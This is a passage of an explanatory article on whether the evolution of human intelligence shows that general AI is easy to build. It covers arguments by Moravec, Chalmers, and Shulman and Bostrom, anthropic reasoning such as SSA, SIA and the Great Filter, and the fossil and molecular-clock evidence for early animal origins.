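# How readily evolution finds complex nervous systems, and what this shows about the search for general intelligence

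## What does the argument from evolution to machine intelligence claim?

Since the 1970s, a number of philosophers and computer scientists have argued that the evolution of the human mind is evidence about how hard it is to build artificial intelligence (AI). The human mind is a product of natural selection, the process by which inherited differences that help organisms reproduce become more common over generations. Natural selection took several billion years to produce nervous systems and, in one species, human intelligence. Proponents reason that if a process with no understanding could do this, human intelligence can't be very hard to produce, and engineers should be able to produce it too. Other writers reply that one success on one planet is weak evidence about the odds, because a planet where evolution never got that far would have no one on it to observe the failure.

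### Evolution as a search

In this argument, evolution counts as a search in the computer science sense, meaning a procedure that tries possible designs until one passes a test. Copying errors in genes produce new variants, as does the mixing of two parents' genes in sexual species. The test is reproduction, and some variants leave more offspring than others. Because offspring resemble their parents, each round of variation builds on the designs that did well.

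That last feature, retention, greatly shortens the search. The roboticist Moravec (1976) explained why in *The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE*. If a design has to come together all at once, the number of possibilities to examine grows exponentially with the number of parts. If it can come together in stages, the effort grows exponentially only with the size of each stage, and roughly in proportion to the number of stages. For example, twelve parts with ten options each can be assembled in a trillion ways, but finding the right assembly in four stages of three parts takes only about 4,000 trials. Evolution can search in stages like this only if each stage already benefits the organism that has it, because natural selection doesn't favor a mutation now for the value it would have a million years later in combination with another.

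The word "search" can also misleadingly suggest a searcher who wants something. *Cultivating Machine Intelligence* (2026), a speculative paper on evolving AI systems, stresses that evolution had no designer and no objective function, which is a formula for a score that somebody sets out to maximise. The paper is right about the designer but goes a bit too far about the objective function, since reproductive success serves as one. Intelligence increased reproductive success in some animals at some times, and the rest of the time selection acted on other traits, such as resistance to parasites.

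### Terms and dates

A neuron is a cell specialised for carrying signals, and a nervous system is an animal's network of neurons. Sponges and placozoans (tiny flat sea animals) are the only animals without one, according to Richter, Loesel and colleagues (2010). *Invertebrate neurophylogeny*, their paper, is a glossary written because zoologists had no agreed meaning even for "brain". It defines a brain as the most prominent cluster of neurons at the front of an animal. A jellyfish has no front, so by this definition it has no brain, whatever its neurons can do. A complex nervous system here means many neurons organised into a central brain that supports learning and flexible behaviour. A body plan is the basic layout shared by a major group of animals: its symmetry, gut, muscles, limbs and nerves. For example, insects have jointed legs and a nerve cord along the belly, while vertebrates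 have the cord along the back.

General intelligence is the ability to learn and solve problems across very many kinds of task, at about the human level unless stated otherwise. For machines, the philosopher David Chalmers sets the threshold at average human intelligence and judges it by behaviour alone, without first settling whether the machine is conscious.

Most of the dates below come from *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2012), which gives the most careful version of the evolutionary argument. The date for the start of life is from *Cultivating Machine Intelligence*, and the age of our species is from *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* (2026), a paper on the survival value of intelligence. The last common ancestor of two or more lineages is the most recent species from which they all descend.

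| Approximate date | Event |
|---|---|
| 4.54 billion years ago | The Earth forms |
| 3.8 billion years ago | Simple self-replicating molecules |
| Between 1 billion and 560 million years ago | First nervous systems; the first animals are at least as old |
| At least 560 million years ago | Last common ancestor of humans and octopuses, a tiny wormlike animal with a very primitive nervous system |
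| 300 million years ago | Last common ancestor of humans and crows |
| 100 million years ago | Last common ancestor of humans and elephants |
| 6 million years ago | Last common ancestor of humans and chimpanzees |
| 300,000 years ago | Our own species |

Life therefore existed for at least 2.8 billion years before the first neurons evolved. The evolution from the first nerve nets to the human brain, which has roughly 86 billion neurons, took less than a billion years.

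### Moravec's analogy and Chalmers's premises

Moravec's essay argues that because intelligence evolved in several lineages, it "need not be so difficult to construct as is sometimes assumed". The essay opens with examples of intelligent animals. Vertebrates and molluscs, he pointed out, evolved large brains separately, from a common ancestor with little more than a primitive net of nerves. He described a film in which an octopus tries many times to get at a lobster in a corked fishbowl, then wraps its arms around the bowl and pulls out the cork. He also cited birds, which do some of their best learning with parts of the forebrain that mammals lack. Some of his biology is out of date, but the argument doesn't depend on those details.

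Moravec then compared the situation to flight. Birds, bats and insects had shown that heavier-than-air flight was possible long before people managed it. Later retellings tend to omit his second point, that flight is very hard with a weak engine and easy with a strong one. He thought AI researchers similarly lacked power, since by his estimate their computers fell short of an intelligent nervous system by a factor of a million. He thought electronics could close the gap in a decade. *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3* (Moravec, 1998) returns to this theme and adds that the capacity of computers had been growing about ten million times faster than that of nervous systems did during our evolution.

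John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, was not persuaded by Moravec's argument. *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976), a note on file under his initials, grants that the shortest path to AI may well include the million-fold increase in computing power. But McCarthy saw no guarantee that the ideas of the time would produce human-level intelligence even with a billion times the power, and he suspected that existing computers might do it if someone programmed them well enough. He also objected to taking animals as a guide to design, since "not every possibility of design is also a possibility of evolution". If he was right about computing power, Moravec's growth rates matter much less than they seem. Animals show that some arrangement of matter is intelligent, but not that more computing power is what engineers lack.

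Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, reduced the argument to two premises and a conclusion:

1. Evolution produced human-level intelligence.
2. If evolution produced human-level intelligence, then we can produce AI before long.
3. So, barring defeaters, there will be AI before long.

"Defeaters" are things like disasters or a decision not to build the machines. "Before long" means within centuries, a much looser deadline than Moravec's decade. Chalmers supports the second premise by arguing that evolution worked without intelligence or forethought, so people, who have both, should in principle be able to do the same thing much faster.

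Chalmers listed some objections a critic could raise. Perhaps evolution needed a history too complex for anyone to duplicate, or an enormous amount of luck. To rule these out, he proposed a stronger first premise, that evolution produced human-level intelligence "mechanically and nonmiraculously". This makes the second premise easier to accept. But Chalmers counted extraordinary luck among the things that "nonmiraculously" excludes, so the first premise is now partly a claim about the odds, which are what is in dispute, rather than just a fact about the past.

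Chalmers was more cautious two years later, in *The Singularity: A Reply* (2012). He still called the argument worth taking seriously, and he answered the worry about complexity by noting that artificial evolution would only have to run some relevantly similar process, not repeat the whole history of life. But he now gave the evolutionary argument "a secondary role", behind an argument that engineers could copy the human brain in simulation.

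### Two arguments that share a premise

What had changed his emphasis was in part the paper by Carl Shulman and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who noticed that people were running two different arguments together. Both begin in the same way:

- Evolution produced human intelligence.
- If it did so, then human intelligence is a "non-hard" thing for evolution to produce.

From there, the *argument from problem difficulty* goes on:

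- If it is non-hard for evolution, then it is not extremely difficult for engineers to produce human-level machine intelligence.
- If it is not extremely difficult for engineers, they will probably do it before too long.

The argument here uses evolution to estimate how hard the problem is, and engineers may use any method to solve it. The estimate is supposed to show that, among all possible algorithms, those that yield human-level intelligence on practical hardware are not too difficult to find. Shulman and Bostrom wanted more support for the step from evolution to engineers. Someone might take that step out of general confidence in human ingenuity, but that confidence needs evidence from outside the evolutionary argument. A person with enough of it doesn't need the evolutionary argument, because they expect engineers to solve even problems that are extremely difficult for blind search.

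The *argument from evolutionary algorithms* is more literal:

- Before long, we will be able to run genetic algorithms on computers fast enough to match, on a human timescale, all the relevant selection in our evolutionary past.
- So we will be able to get comparable results, including systems with human-level intelligence.

A genetic algorithm is a program that copies, varies and selects candidate solutions, much as evolution does with organisms. This version of the argument relies on computing power rather than anyone's cleverness. Shulman and Bostrom judged that even another century of steady hardware progress would not provide enough, unless shortcuts reduced the requirement by many orders of magnitude.

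The two arguments can therefore fail separately. A shortage of computing power would defeat the second but not the first. Both, however, rely on the premise about non-hardness. If it is false, evolution's success is not evidence that the problem is easy, and an engineer trying to repeat that success by brute-force evolution might have to simulate a vast number of planets to succeed once.

### Hard and Non-hard Intelligence

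To pin down what "non-hard" excludes, Shulman and Bostrom described two possible worlds.

In *Non-hard Intelligence*, a smooth path of small improvements leads from the simplest nervous systems to brains like ours, because many simple algorithms for intelligence exist and are easy to discover. On this view, most planets with life also develop human-level intelligence.

Under the *Hard Intelligence* hypothesis, workable algorithms are rare and no smooth path leads to them. Evolution therefore needs extraordinary luck to produce human-level intelligence, which arises on only one in $10^{1000}$ planets with life. The observable universe contains an estimated $10^{80}$ atoms, so if the hypothesis is true, we should expect no other example anywhere we could ever look.

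These two hypotheses are extremes, and intelligence might instead arise on one living planet in a thousand, or one in a trillion. Each hypothesis also combines a claim about whether the path is smooth with a claim about how often intelligence evolves, and one could be true without the other. For example, a smooth path might begin from a kind of neuron that almost never evolves. Still, the extremes illustrate the difficulty that, under either hypothesis, every civilisation that evolves will find that evolution succeeded on its own planet.

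### Possible, reliable, soon

Three separate claims travel under the name of the evolutionary argument, and they need very different amounts of evidence.

Human beings show that general intelligence is *possible* in a physical system. One example is enough to prove this, even if it arose by a one-in-$10^{1000}$ accident. This part of Moravec's analogy with birds is hard to dispute, at least for anyone who agrees that the brain works by physical processes.

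The claim that evolution finds intelligence *reliably* is about how often evolution would produce intelligence if it ran again from similar beginnings. One success cannot establish that claim without further assumptions. Both of Shulman and Bostrom's arguments use it as a premise, and most of the biological evidence bears on it.

Even if evolution reliably finds general intelligence, it doesn't follow that engineers will build it soon. A search can succeed every time and still need a billion years and a planet full of animals. Engineers might also succeed soon without that reliability, by finding a route that evolution never took. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND review drafted primarily by language models, reports central estimates in the 2030s from prediction markets and from models of computing trends, a median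 of 2047 from a large survey of experts, and predictions of one to four years from some leaders of AI companies. Human evolution is the same fact for all of these forecasters, so it can't explain why one forecast is two years and another is twenty.

### What "readily" depends on

Suppose that some improvement to a nervous system has a chance $p$ of appearing in any one birth, and that $N$ births take place. If the births are independent, the chance that it appears at least once is

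$$1-(1-p)^N \approx 1-e^{-pN}.$$

In an invented example, a species with a million births a year has a trillion births in a million years. The total varies with the birth rate and the number of years.

| Chance per birth ($p$) | Births ($N$) | Expected appearances ($pN$) | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a billion | $10^{12}$ | 1,000 | Practically certain |
| 1 in $10^{15}$ | $10^{12}$ | 0.001 | 0.1% |
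| 1 in $10^{15}$ | $10^{16}$ | 10 | 99.995% |

The second and third rows show the same improvement. It seems very unlikely to evolve in a single species but almost certain to evolve among ten thousand, so calling a trait easy or hard to evolve makes little sense without stating the size of the search.

The chance of evolving intelligence also depends on what the environment rewards. Suppose the improvement in the first row gives a net benefit in only one birth out of ten thousand and dies out everywhere else. The number of births that count falls to $10^8$, and the expected number of useful appearances falls from 1,000 to 0.1. The chance of at least one useful appearance drops from near-certainty to about 10%, even though the mutation is no rarer. Shulman and Bostrom give reasons to think that intelligence often faces this problem, because better brains can use more energy and take longer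 to mature, and animals that die young have little time to benefit from learning. An engineer who runs an evolutionary algorithm can avoid some of this by rewarding intelligence in every trial. *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* argues that 300,000 years is far too short a time to show that general intelligence is a successful strategy for a species, but that is a separate question from how easily intelligence evolves, since a trait can be easy to evolve and still bad for survival in the long run.

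We can apply the same arithmetic to the whole Earth. Shulman and Bostrom cite a very rough estimate by the computer scientist Eric Baum that between $10^{30}$ and $10^{40}$ creatures have ever lived. If we take the upper figure and crudely count each creature as one independent trial at producing human-level intelligence, the chance per creature must be about 7 in $10^{41}$ for a planet like ours to have an even chance of success. Under Hard Intelligence, the chance per creature is about 1 in $10^{1040}$. In either case, people who look back over their planet's history will find at least one success.

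## Why does our own existence not show that intelligence evolves easily?

Every civilisation finds that intelligence evolved in its own past because of an observation selection effect, a bias that arises because observers only see situations that contain observers. Sandberg, in *Observer selection effects*, illustrates selection effects with a problem from the Second World War. The statistician Abraham Wald was asked where to armour aircraft, using data on the bullet holes in planes that had come back. He recommended armouring the places without holes, since planes hit there hadn't returned. Our planet is like a plane that came back. If intelligence needs an unusually stable star, a chemical fluke and a long series of improbable evolutionary steps, every intelligent species will find all of these in its past.

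In *What can evolution tell us about the feasibility of artificial intelligence?*, Shulman compares intelligence with biological sonar. The presence of sonar on Earth is evidence that it isn't extremely hard to evolve, because if it were, we would expect to find none. Human intelligence doesn't provide the same evidence, because we would find it here however hard it was to evolve.

### Is one success any evidence at all?

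Bayes' theorem makes the question precise. To weigh evidence $E$, we multiply the odds between two hypotheses by the ratio of the probabilities they give to $E$:

$$\frac{P(\text{easy}\mid E)}{P(\text{hard}\mid E)}=\frac{P(\text{easy})}{P(\text{hard})}\times\frac{P(E\mid \text{easy})}{P(E\mid \text{hard})}.$$

In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter reasoned that observers are bound to find that life began on their own planet. The probability of that evidence is therefore 1 whether life begins easily or rarely, so the ratio of the two probabilities is also 1 and the evidence doesn't change the odds.

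Whitmire objects in *Abiogenesis* (2022) and *The Abiogenesis Timescale* (2025) that Carter mishandles old evidence. After a coin has landed heads three times, we still judge hypotheses about it by how probable three heads was before the flips, which is 1/8 for a fair coin, rather than setting that probability to 1 under every hypothesis. Whitmire treats the young Earth in the same way. Before life began, the chance that it would was close to 1 if the process is easy and, he argues, below 1/10 if it is hard. If the two hypotheses start out equally likely, the fact that life began makes "easy" at least about 91% likely.

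Whitmire is right that evidence still counts after we know it. However, someone who flips a coin sees the result whichever way it lands, whereas nobody would have been on Earth to record that intelligence had failed to evolve. His example of conception is harder to dismiss. Your existence is evidence that your parents weren't using contraception, even though you could never have observed your own absence. If the yearly chance of conception is 85% without contraception and 1% with it, a 50% probability that they weren't using it rises to 99%. But couples of both kinds exist, and we know that those without contraception have more children, whereas "intelligence evolves easily" and "intelligence evolves with great difficulty" are claims about all planets, and only one of them is true. To reason from our existence then, we need a further rule, and philosophers disagree about which one to use.

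### God's Coin Toss

Shulman and Bostrom compare the two leading rules with a thought experiment. God tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, he creates ten people, in rooms numbered 1 to 10. If it lands tails, he creates a thousand people, in rooms 1 to 1,000. Nobody can see or talk to anyone else. You are one of these people and know the set-up, and you then learn that your room is one of the first ten. How likely is it that the coin landed heads?

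Under the Self-Sampling Assumption (SSA), you reason as if you were a random sample from all observers in your reference class, meaning the set of observers you count yourself among. Take the class to be everyone God created. Before you see the number, heads and tails are equally likely, because everyone in the class is in your position whichever way the coin fell. Under heads, everyone then finds a number from 1 to 10. Under tails, only one person in a hundred does. So

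$$P(\text{heads}\mid \text{first ten rooms})=\frac{\tfrac12\times 1}{\tfrac12\times 1+\tfrac12\times\tfrac{1}{100}}=\frac{100}{101}.$$

Under the Self-Indication Assumption (SIA), you take your existence as a reason to favour hypotheses on which more observers like you exist. Shulman and Bostrom combine it with SSA and call the combination SIA for short. You multiply the ordinary probability of each hypothesis by the number of observers in your situation, then rescale so that the probabilities add up to 1. Before you see the number, tails is a hundred times as likely as heads, because a thousand people are in your situation under tails and ten under heads. Once you see it, ten people are in your situation either way, so the odds are even again.

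| Rule | Probability of heads before you know your room | After you learn it is one of the first ten |
|---|---|---|
| SSA | 1/2 | 100/101 (about 99%) |
| SIA | 1/101 (about 1%) | 1/2 |

Learning your room number shifts the odds towards heads by a factor of 100 under either rule. The rules differ only in the odds they give before you learn it, because they disagree about whether merely existing is evidence about how the coin landed.

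Shulman's slides give an analogy that makes SIA look natural. A radio show tosses a coin and calls one random number from the directory if it lands heads, or a hundred if it lands tails. If your phone rings, tails is a hundred times as likely as heads. On this view, existing is like getting the call. The analogy's weak point is that you were already there before the phone rang and might not have been called, but no one is around beforehand waiting to exist. In *Is Many Likelier than Few?*, Ćirković examined several arguments for SIA and judged them flawed or, at best, inconclusive.

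### Hard and Non-hard Intelligence under each rule

If the reference class is evolved intelligent beings, the self-sampling assumption (SSA) leaves the odds unchanged, because all such beings come from planets where intelligence evolved, whether that happens on most living planets (Non-hard Intelligence) or on one in $10^{1000}$ (Hard Intelligence). Under the self-indication assumption (SIA), Non-hard Intelligence gains a factor of about $10^{1000}$, since it implies about that many times more planets with people like us. Even if all the other evidence made Hard Intelligence a trillion trillion times as likely as Non-hard Intelligence, someone using SIA would still favour Non-hard Intelligence by $10^{976}$ to 1.

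The SSA result holds only if somebody exists somewhere. Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026), in *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*, consider $N$ planets that each have a chance $p$ of producing observers. They conclude that our existence is evidence against values of $p$ much below $1/N$, and that we can infer little else from it. The observable universe has about $2\times10^{22}$ stars. If nothing lay beyond it and every star had a living planet, Hard Intelligence would give only about two chances in $10^{978}$ that anyone exists. The hypothesis is therefore credible only if the universe is vastly larger than the part we can see, though inflationary cosmology does favour an infinite universe, as Neal (2006) notes in *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning*.

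In *Implications of the Pessimistic Lower Limit on the Drake Equation*, Baak and Snoek (2026) use our existence to set a lower limit on the expected number of technological civilisations in the observable universe. If that number is below 0.051, the chance of at least one civilisation is below 5%, so they exclude such values with 95% confidence. In 2018, Sandberg and two co-authors had sampled the uncertain factors in such estimates and found a 38% chance that we are alone in the observable universe. Baak and Snoek got 26% when they repeated the exercise, and 2.4% after applying their limit. But an observable universe is the region around an observer, so every civilisation will count at least one in its own, however rare civilisations are. The limit therefore depends on the assumption that the whole universe is not much larger than the region we can observe.

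In *Beyond Mediocrity*, Balbi and Lingam (2023) similarly found that life arising once on Earth puts only a weak lower bound on the probability of life arising, and that the probabilities a researcher starts with strongly influence the estimate.

### The trouble with SSA

SSA requires a choice of reference class, and the answer can depend on that choice. In God's Coin Toss, if the reference class includes only people who have found themselves in the first ten rooms, learning your room number leaves the probability of heads at 1/2.

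The choice of reference class has an even larger effect on the question of evolution. Suppose simple animals evolve on every living planet under both hypotheses, and a planet with people has a billion animals for each person. If animals count as observers, about one observer in a billion is human-level under Non-hard Intelligence, and about one in $10^{1009}$ under Hard Intelligence. The fact that you are human-level then favours Non-hard Intelligence by a factor of $10^{1000}$, as it does under SIA. The claim that our existence is uninformative therefore depends on leaving animals out of the reference class. Neal objects that such a choice corresponds to no factual belief about the world, so it shouldn't affect our factual beliefs.

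Neal also objects to what SSA implies about the future. You are roughly the 60 billionth human. If there will only ever be 200 billion humans, your position is a thousand times more probable than if there will be 200 trillion, so SSA multiplies the odds of an early end by a thousand. Some philosophers accept this "Doomsday Argument", but Neal thinks it is absurd.

Brewer and colleagues reply that the reference-class problem is only apparent. Suppose Alice, who is Welsh, treats herself as a random sample from the combined population of Wales and the United States. Her being Welsh is then evidence that the Welsh share of that population is large. If she uses a wider group instead, the Welsh share of it is the Welsh share of the two countries' population multiplied by the two countries' share of the wider group, and her being Welsh is evidence about both. Her conclusions stay the same as long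 as the class is wide enough for the question. This argument works well for shares of a population, but it seems less successful for the question of how often life becomes intelligent, where including animals in the class changes the verdict from "almost no information" to overwhelming support for easy evolution.

### The trouble with SIA

The self-indication assumption (SIA) avoids the Doomsday Argument, and its results don't depend on the size of the reference class, as long as the class includes everyone who could have your evidence. Widening the class adds observers, which raises the probability of a hypothesis, but it also makes your observations a smaller share of the class, which lowers the probability by the same factor.

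The self-indication assumption (SIA) can make someone so confident in a theory that observations hardly change their mind. In Bostrom's example of the Presumptuous Philosopher, one theory implies that the universe contains ten trillion intelligent species and another implies ten. Both fit the ordinary evidence equally well. A philosopher who uses SIA favours the first theory by a trillion to one, and still favours it after an experiment contradicts it, because the chance of fraud or error in the experiment is greater than one in a trillion. Shulman and Bostrom add that if you give any positive probability to a world with infinitely many observers like you, SIA makes you certain of it. Someone who doesn't accept this kind of reasoning in cosmology has little reason to accept it as an argument that brains evolve easily.

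### Conditioning on all the evidence

Neal proposes dropping both rules. In his method, full non-indexical conditioning, you take everything you remember, down to the name of your kindergarten teacher, and ask how probable it is under each hypothesis that someone with exactly those memories exists. "Non-indexical" means that you leave out the fact that this someone is you.

Say that each of $C$ suitable planets has a tiny chance $\epsilon$ of producing a person with your memories. The chance that such a person exists is about $\epsilon C$. If a rival hypothesis allows intelligence on only a fraction $f$ of those planets, the chance is $\epsilon fC$, and the evidence favours the first hypothesis by $1/f$. With $f=10^{-1000}$ we are back at the SIA result, this time without a reference class. (Neal sets aside universes so large that they probably contain several people with your exact memories.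 In a large enough universe, such a person is almost certain to exist on either hypothesis, and the factor disappears.)

Neal's method avoids some silly intermediate steps. There are about $10^{21}$ times as many bacteria as humans on Earth. Under SIA, the odds that bacteria are intelligent observers are first multiplied by $10^{21}$, and a second step cancels the gain because you are not a bacterium. Under SSA alone, only the second step applies, so the odds fall by a factor of $10^{21}$. Under Neal's method, the odds don't change, because the inner life of bacteria has no bearing on whether a human with your memories exists. Neal defends the Presumptuous Philosopher's conclusion when the theories differ in how densely observers occur, as Hard and Non-hard Intelligence do, though he grants that some unease may remain when the factor is a trillion or more. He draws no clear conclusion when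 the theories differ in the size of the universe.

Brewer and colleagues think that Neal left out part of the evidence. In a universe with $M$ observers, the chance that one of them has your memories is $\epsilon M$, and the chance that you are that one is $1/M$. The product is $\epsilon$ for any $M$ of at least 1. They calculate that without the second factor, a woman who had spent her whole life in a jail cell could become 99.9% sure that life arises on more than one suitable planet in a thousand, if she started from a prior that spreads belief evenly over orders of magnitude.

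The advice to "use all the evidence" doesn't settle the matter, because people disagree about whether "this is me" is part of the evidence. *Inference by Multiple Identical Observers* (2024) compares two probability rules on a similar model of life on many planets. As the number of planets grows, an observer learns nothing from existing under one rule but learns something under the other. The paper concludes that it is hard to choose between the rules from this example alone.

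### An empty sky and simulated observers

Even someone who accepts the self-indication assumption (SIA) can't conclude that intelligence is as easy to evolve as possible, because we observe more than our own existence. Humans appeared 4.5 billion years after the Earth formed. If intelligence usually evolved quickly, there would be more civilisations but fewer late ones like ours. We also see no aliens. If aliens were common, they might have colonised the Earth before humans could evolve. The economist Robin Hanson calls whatever barriers explain their absence the Great Filter.

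The filter could lie before intelligence, so that civilisations rarely arise, or after it, so that they arise often but then destroy themselves or never cross interstellar space. SIA strongly favours a late filter, because it allows many more observers in our position. Suppose, for illustration, that you give a late filter a probability of 0.1%, and that it would allow a million times as many civilisations like ours as an early one. After applying SIA, you would favour the late filter by about a thousand to one. So SIA can reconcile easy evolution with the lack of visible alien civilisations, but only by lowering our estimate of our own prospects. Shulman and Bostrom also cite Katja Grace's argument that a late filter should make us think very powerful AI is less likely, since AI ought to be better than people at crossing space.

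*Conflict between anthropic reasoning and observation* describes a related puzzle. If even a few civilisations spread across their galaxies, nearly all observers belong to one of those civilisations, so we should expect to belong to one too, but we don't. Either almost no civilisation grows that large, or something is wrong with reasoning as if we were typical observers.

Simulated people complicate the SIA result further. If computer simulations of brains can be conscious, advanced civilisations could simulate enormous numbers of people with experiences like ours. Under SIA, even a small initial credence that we are such simulations grows to near certainty. The number of observers like us then depends mainly on how much of the universe's computing resources civilisations control. Once civilisations are common enough to control most of those resources, having intelligence evolve in more places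 adds few observers. On this reasoning, intelligence might be several orders of magnitude rarer than once per solar system, though still nowhere near as rare as one planet in $10^{1000}$.

### Which evidence survives the selection effect

Under SSA with a reference class of evolved intelligent beings, our existence is not evidence about how easily intelligence evolves, but we can still learn from the rest of the biological record. Observer selection guarantees only that our ancestry includes every step intelligence requires, however improbable. Shulman and Bostrom give the example of echolocation. Suppose you think it equally likely that echolocation occurs on 1% or on 100% of planets with observers. Finding it on Earth then makes the second hypothesis a hundred times as likely as the first. Traits outside our line of descent, such as echolocation, are therefore fair evidence about how easily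 they evolve on planets like ours.

A trait that our ancestors did need can also be informative if it evolved again in another lineage, because our existence didn't require it to evolve again. When intelligence evolved is also informative, because our ancestors could have become intelligent at any point before the Earth became uninhabitable. Shulman remarks that if intelligence had appeared in the first 1% of the habitable period, this would have been a strong sign that it evolves very easily.

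A history without disasters is much weaker evidence that disasters are rare than it seems, because planets that were sterilised have no observers. Sandberg considers a disaster that strikes a planet with probability $P$ and, if it does, sterilises it with probability $Q$. Among planets that still have observers, the share with such a disaster in their past is $P(1-Q)/(1-PQ)$. With $P=50\%$ and $Q=90\%$, that share is only 9%. Survivors who judged the disaster's frequency from their own records would therefore greatly underestimate it.

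### Why a second origin is informative

We can compare two hypotheses about a trait that intelligence requires. Under *Easy*, a lineage with the opportunity to evolve the trait does so half the time, and under *Fluke*, one time in a million. We start with even odds and look at one other lineage, which separated from ours before the trait appeared and had a similar opportunity.

| Evidence | Probability if Easy | Probability if Fluke | Probability of Easy afterwards |
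|---|---|---|---|
| Our own ancestors evolved the trait | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| The other lineage evolved it too | 0.5 | 0.000001 | 99.9998% |
| The other lineage did not evolve it | 0.5 | 0.999999 | 33% |

The probabilities in the top row are both 1 because, under SSA, only lineages that evolved the trait have descendants who ask how easily it evolves. This selection effect does not apply to the other lineage, so its success multiplies the odds in favour of Easy by the full 500,000. Even a biologist who started at 1,000 to 1 against Easy would end at 500 to 1 in favour.

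The factor of 500,000 applies only if the biologist picked the lineage in advance. If zoologists instead search a thousand lineages and report any success, then under Fluke they have about one chance in a thousand of finding one, and the factor drops to about 1,000.

Failing to find a second origin changes the odds much less than finding one would, and for human-level intelligence it may hardly change them at all. Shulman and Bostrom point out that humans have taken the niche of dominant tool-user and driven other species extinct, including all the other hominids. If the first intelligent species usually prevents a second, most civilisations will be alone on their planets even where intelligence evolves easily.

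A more serious difficulty is that both lineages may have inherited the same luck. Suppose the trait depends on a gene that only one living planet in $10^{1000}$ ever gets, that their last common ancestor already had this gene, and that lineages with it evolve the trait half the time. Like Easy, this *Lucky Ancestor* hypothesis gives the second origin a probability of 0.5. If we start with equal belief in Easy, Fluke and Lucky Ancestor, the second origin all but eliminates Fluke and leaves the other two at 50% each. Repeated evolution can therefore show that a trait was easy to evolve from what the common ancestor already had, but not how much luck it took to produce that ancestor.

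## Was the animal body plan a chance discovery?

The common ancestor of all animals with brains already had nerves and muscles, so the question becomes whether the animal body itself arose by luck. The evidence comes from rocks and from the genes of living animals.

### What appeared, and when

The record of early animals spans the Ediacaran period (about 635 to 539 million years ago) and the Cambrian, which followed it. The oldest certain animal fossils are fronds such as *Charnia*, which lived 574 million years ago. Carlisle, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *Ediacaran origin and Ediacaran-Cambrian diversification of Metazoa*, describe them as animals that may have been able to sense and contract but had no muscles or nervous system. A relative of jellyfish and corals had appeared by 561 million years ago. The first firm evidence of bilaterians, the animals with a left and a right side, is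 a set of late Ediacaran trails left by animals that moved by waves of muscle contraction.

The University of Oxford's *Spectacular fossil treasure trove pushes back origins of complex animals* (2026) describes more than 700 fossils from Jiangchuan in southwest China, between 554 and 539 million years old. They include worm-like bilaterians and stalked relatives of starfish. The starfish branch had already split from the branch that led to vertebrates, so our own branch must have existed too. The fossils are thin films of carbon, which preserve guts and feeding organs. Most Ediacaran sites preserve only impressions in sandstone, so similar animals may have lived elsewhere without being preserved. About 200 of the fossils are animals, according to Exame's *Fósseis na China revelam que vida surgiu milhões de anos antes* (2026), which also reports that specialists warn that convergent evolution,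 the independent evolution of similar traits in separate lineages, makes the fossils hard to classify. McIlroy (2026), in *Edrathina obditchia, an Ediacaran stem-group ctenophore from the Fermeuse Formation of Newfoundland*, interprets another fossil, about 551 million years old, as an early relative of comb jellies.

Rocks from the first few million years of the Cambrian contain fossils of molluscs and arrow worms. Most major groups of living animals appeared in the Cambrian explosion, which lasted an estimated 13 to 25 million years according to Live Science's *Fossil site in China reveals bevy of complex creatures*.

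A fossil shows that a group existed by a certain date, but the group may be much older. To estimate its real age, biologists use molecular clocks, which convert the genetic differences between living species into years at a rate calibrated with fossils. A calibration needs a minimum age, set by the group's oldest known fossil, and a maximum age, set by older rocks that should have preserved the group but contain no trace of it. Lole Durbin, Anttila and colleagues (2026), in *Re-evaluating molecular clock maximum age calibrations revives pre-Ediacaran divergence estimates for animals*, showed that the estimated age depends heavily on that maximum. In the table, the first row gives the estimates of Carlisle and colleagues and the other rows give those of Lole Durbin and colleagues, all in millions of years ago.

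| Maximum age allowed for animals | First animals | Split between jellyfish and bilaterians | First bilaterians |
|---|---|---|---|
| 609 (Lantian fossils, China) | 599–590 | 587–580 | 578–568 |
| 751 (Kwagunt Formation, USA) | 746 ± 27 | 709 ± 26 | 667 ± 26 |
| 830 (Bitter Springs, Australia) | 791 ± 54 | 745 ± 48 | 692 ± 41 |
| 2,300 (first lasting oxygen in the air) | 814 ± 90 | 764 ± 75 | 705 ± 55 |

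Lole Durbin and colleagues distrust the young dates because of the maximum age that Carlisle and colleagues set for bilaterians. That maximum came from Weng'an in China, where rocks about 587 million years old preserve microscopic life in fine detail but contain no definite animals. The Kheseen rocks of Mongolia preserve many of the same microfossils equally well and also contain no definite animals, yet they formed between 550 and 526 million years ago, when animals certainly existed. The absence of animals at Weng'an is therefore poor evidence that there were none. Lole Durbin and colleagues favour an origin 800 to 700 million years ago, and cite fatty molecules in rocks 650 million years old that appear to come from sponges. Carlisle and colleagues note that others have questioned that evidence.

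The genetic data do limit the estimate somewhat. The maximum age almost triples between the last two rows, but the estimated age of the first animals changes by only 23 million years. Animals therefore seem to have existed for about 50 to 260 million years before the Cambrian began.

Guo, Roper-Smith and colleagues (2026), in *Metazoan diversification characterized by elevated rates of evolution*, used 2,232 traits in 65 kinds of animal to estimate the rate of change on each branch of the family tree. The rate peaked around the end of the Ediacaran, at roughly ten times the background level, on all three timescales they tried. They don't trust the slowdown their method shows after that, because they sampled few of the younger lineages. They conclude that the Cambrian explosion was a burst of diversity built on bodies that had mostly evolved earlier. A tenfold speed-up spread over tens of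 millions of years looks like a search that kept many small improvements, not like one freak mutation, but it doesn't show how likely the search was to begin.

### Genes that lay out a body

In the same analysis, developmental traits were the first to start evolving faster. Development turns a fertilised egg into a body, and the best-known genes that direct it are the Hox genes. Each codes for a protein that switches other genes on or off. Different Hox genes are active at different points between head and tail, and they determine which structures grow there.

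Biologists discovered Hox genes through mutant fruit flies, as *Evolutionary plasticity in nematode Hox gene complements and genomic loci arrangement* recounts. A mutation in one of these genes, *Antennapedia*, makes a fly grow legs on its head in place of antennae. The mutation switches on the fly's existing leg-building programme in the wrong place. In many bilaterians, the Hox genes lie along the chromosome in the same order as the body regions they control. The last common ancestor of flies and humans probably had at least seven of them.

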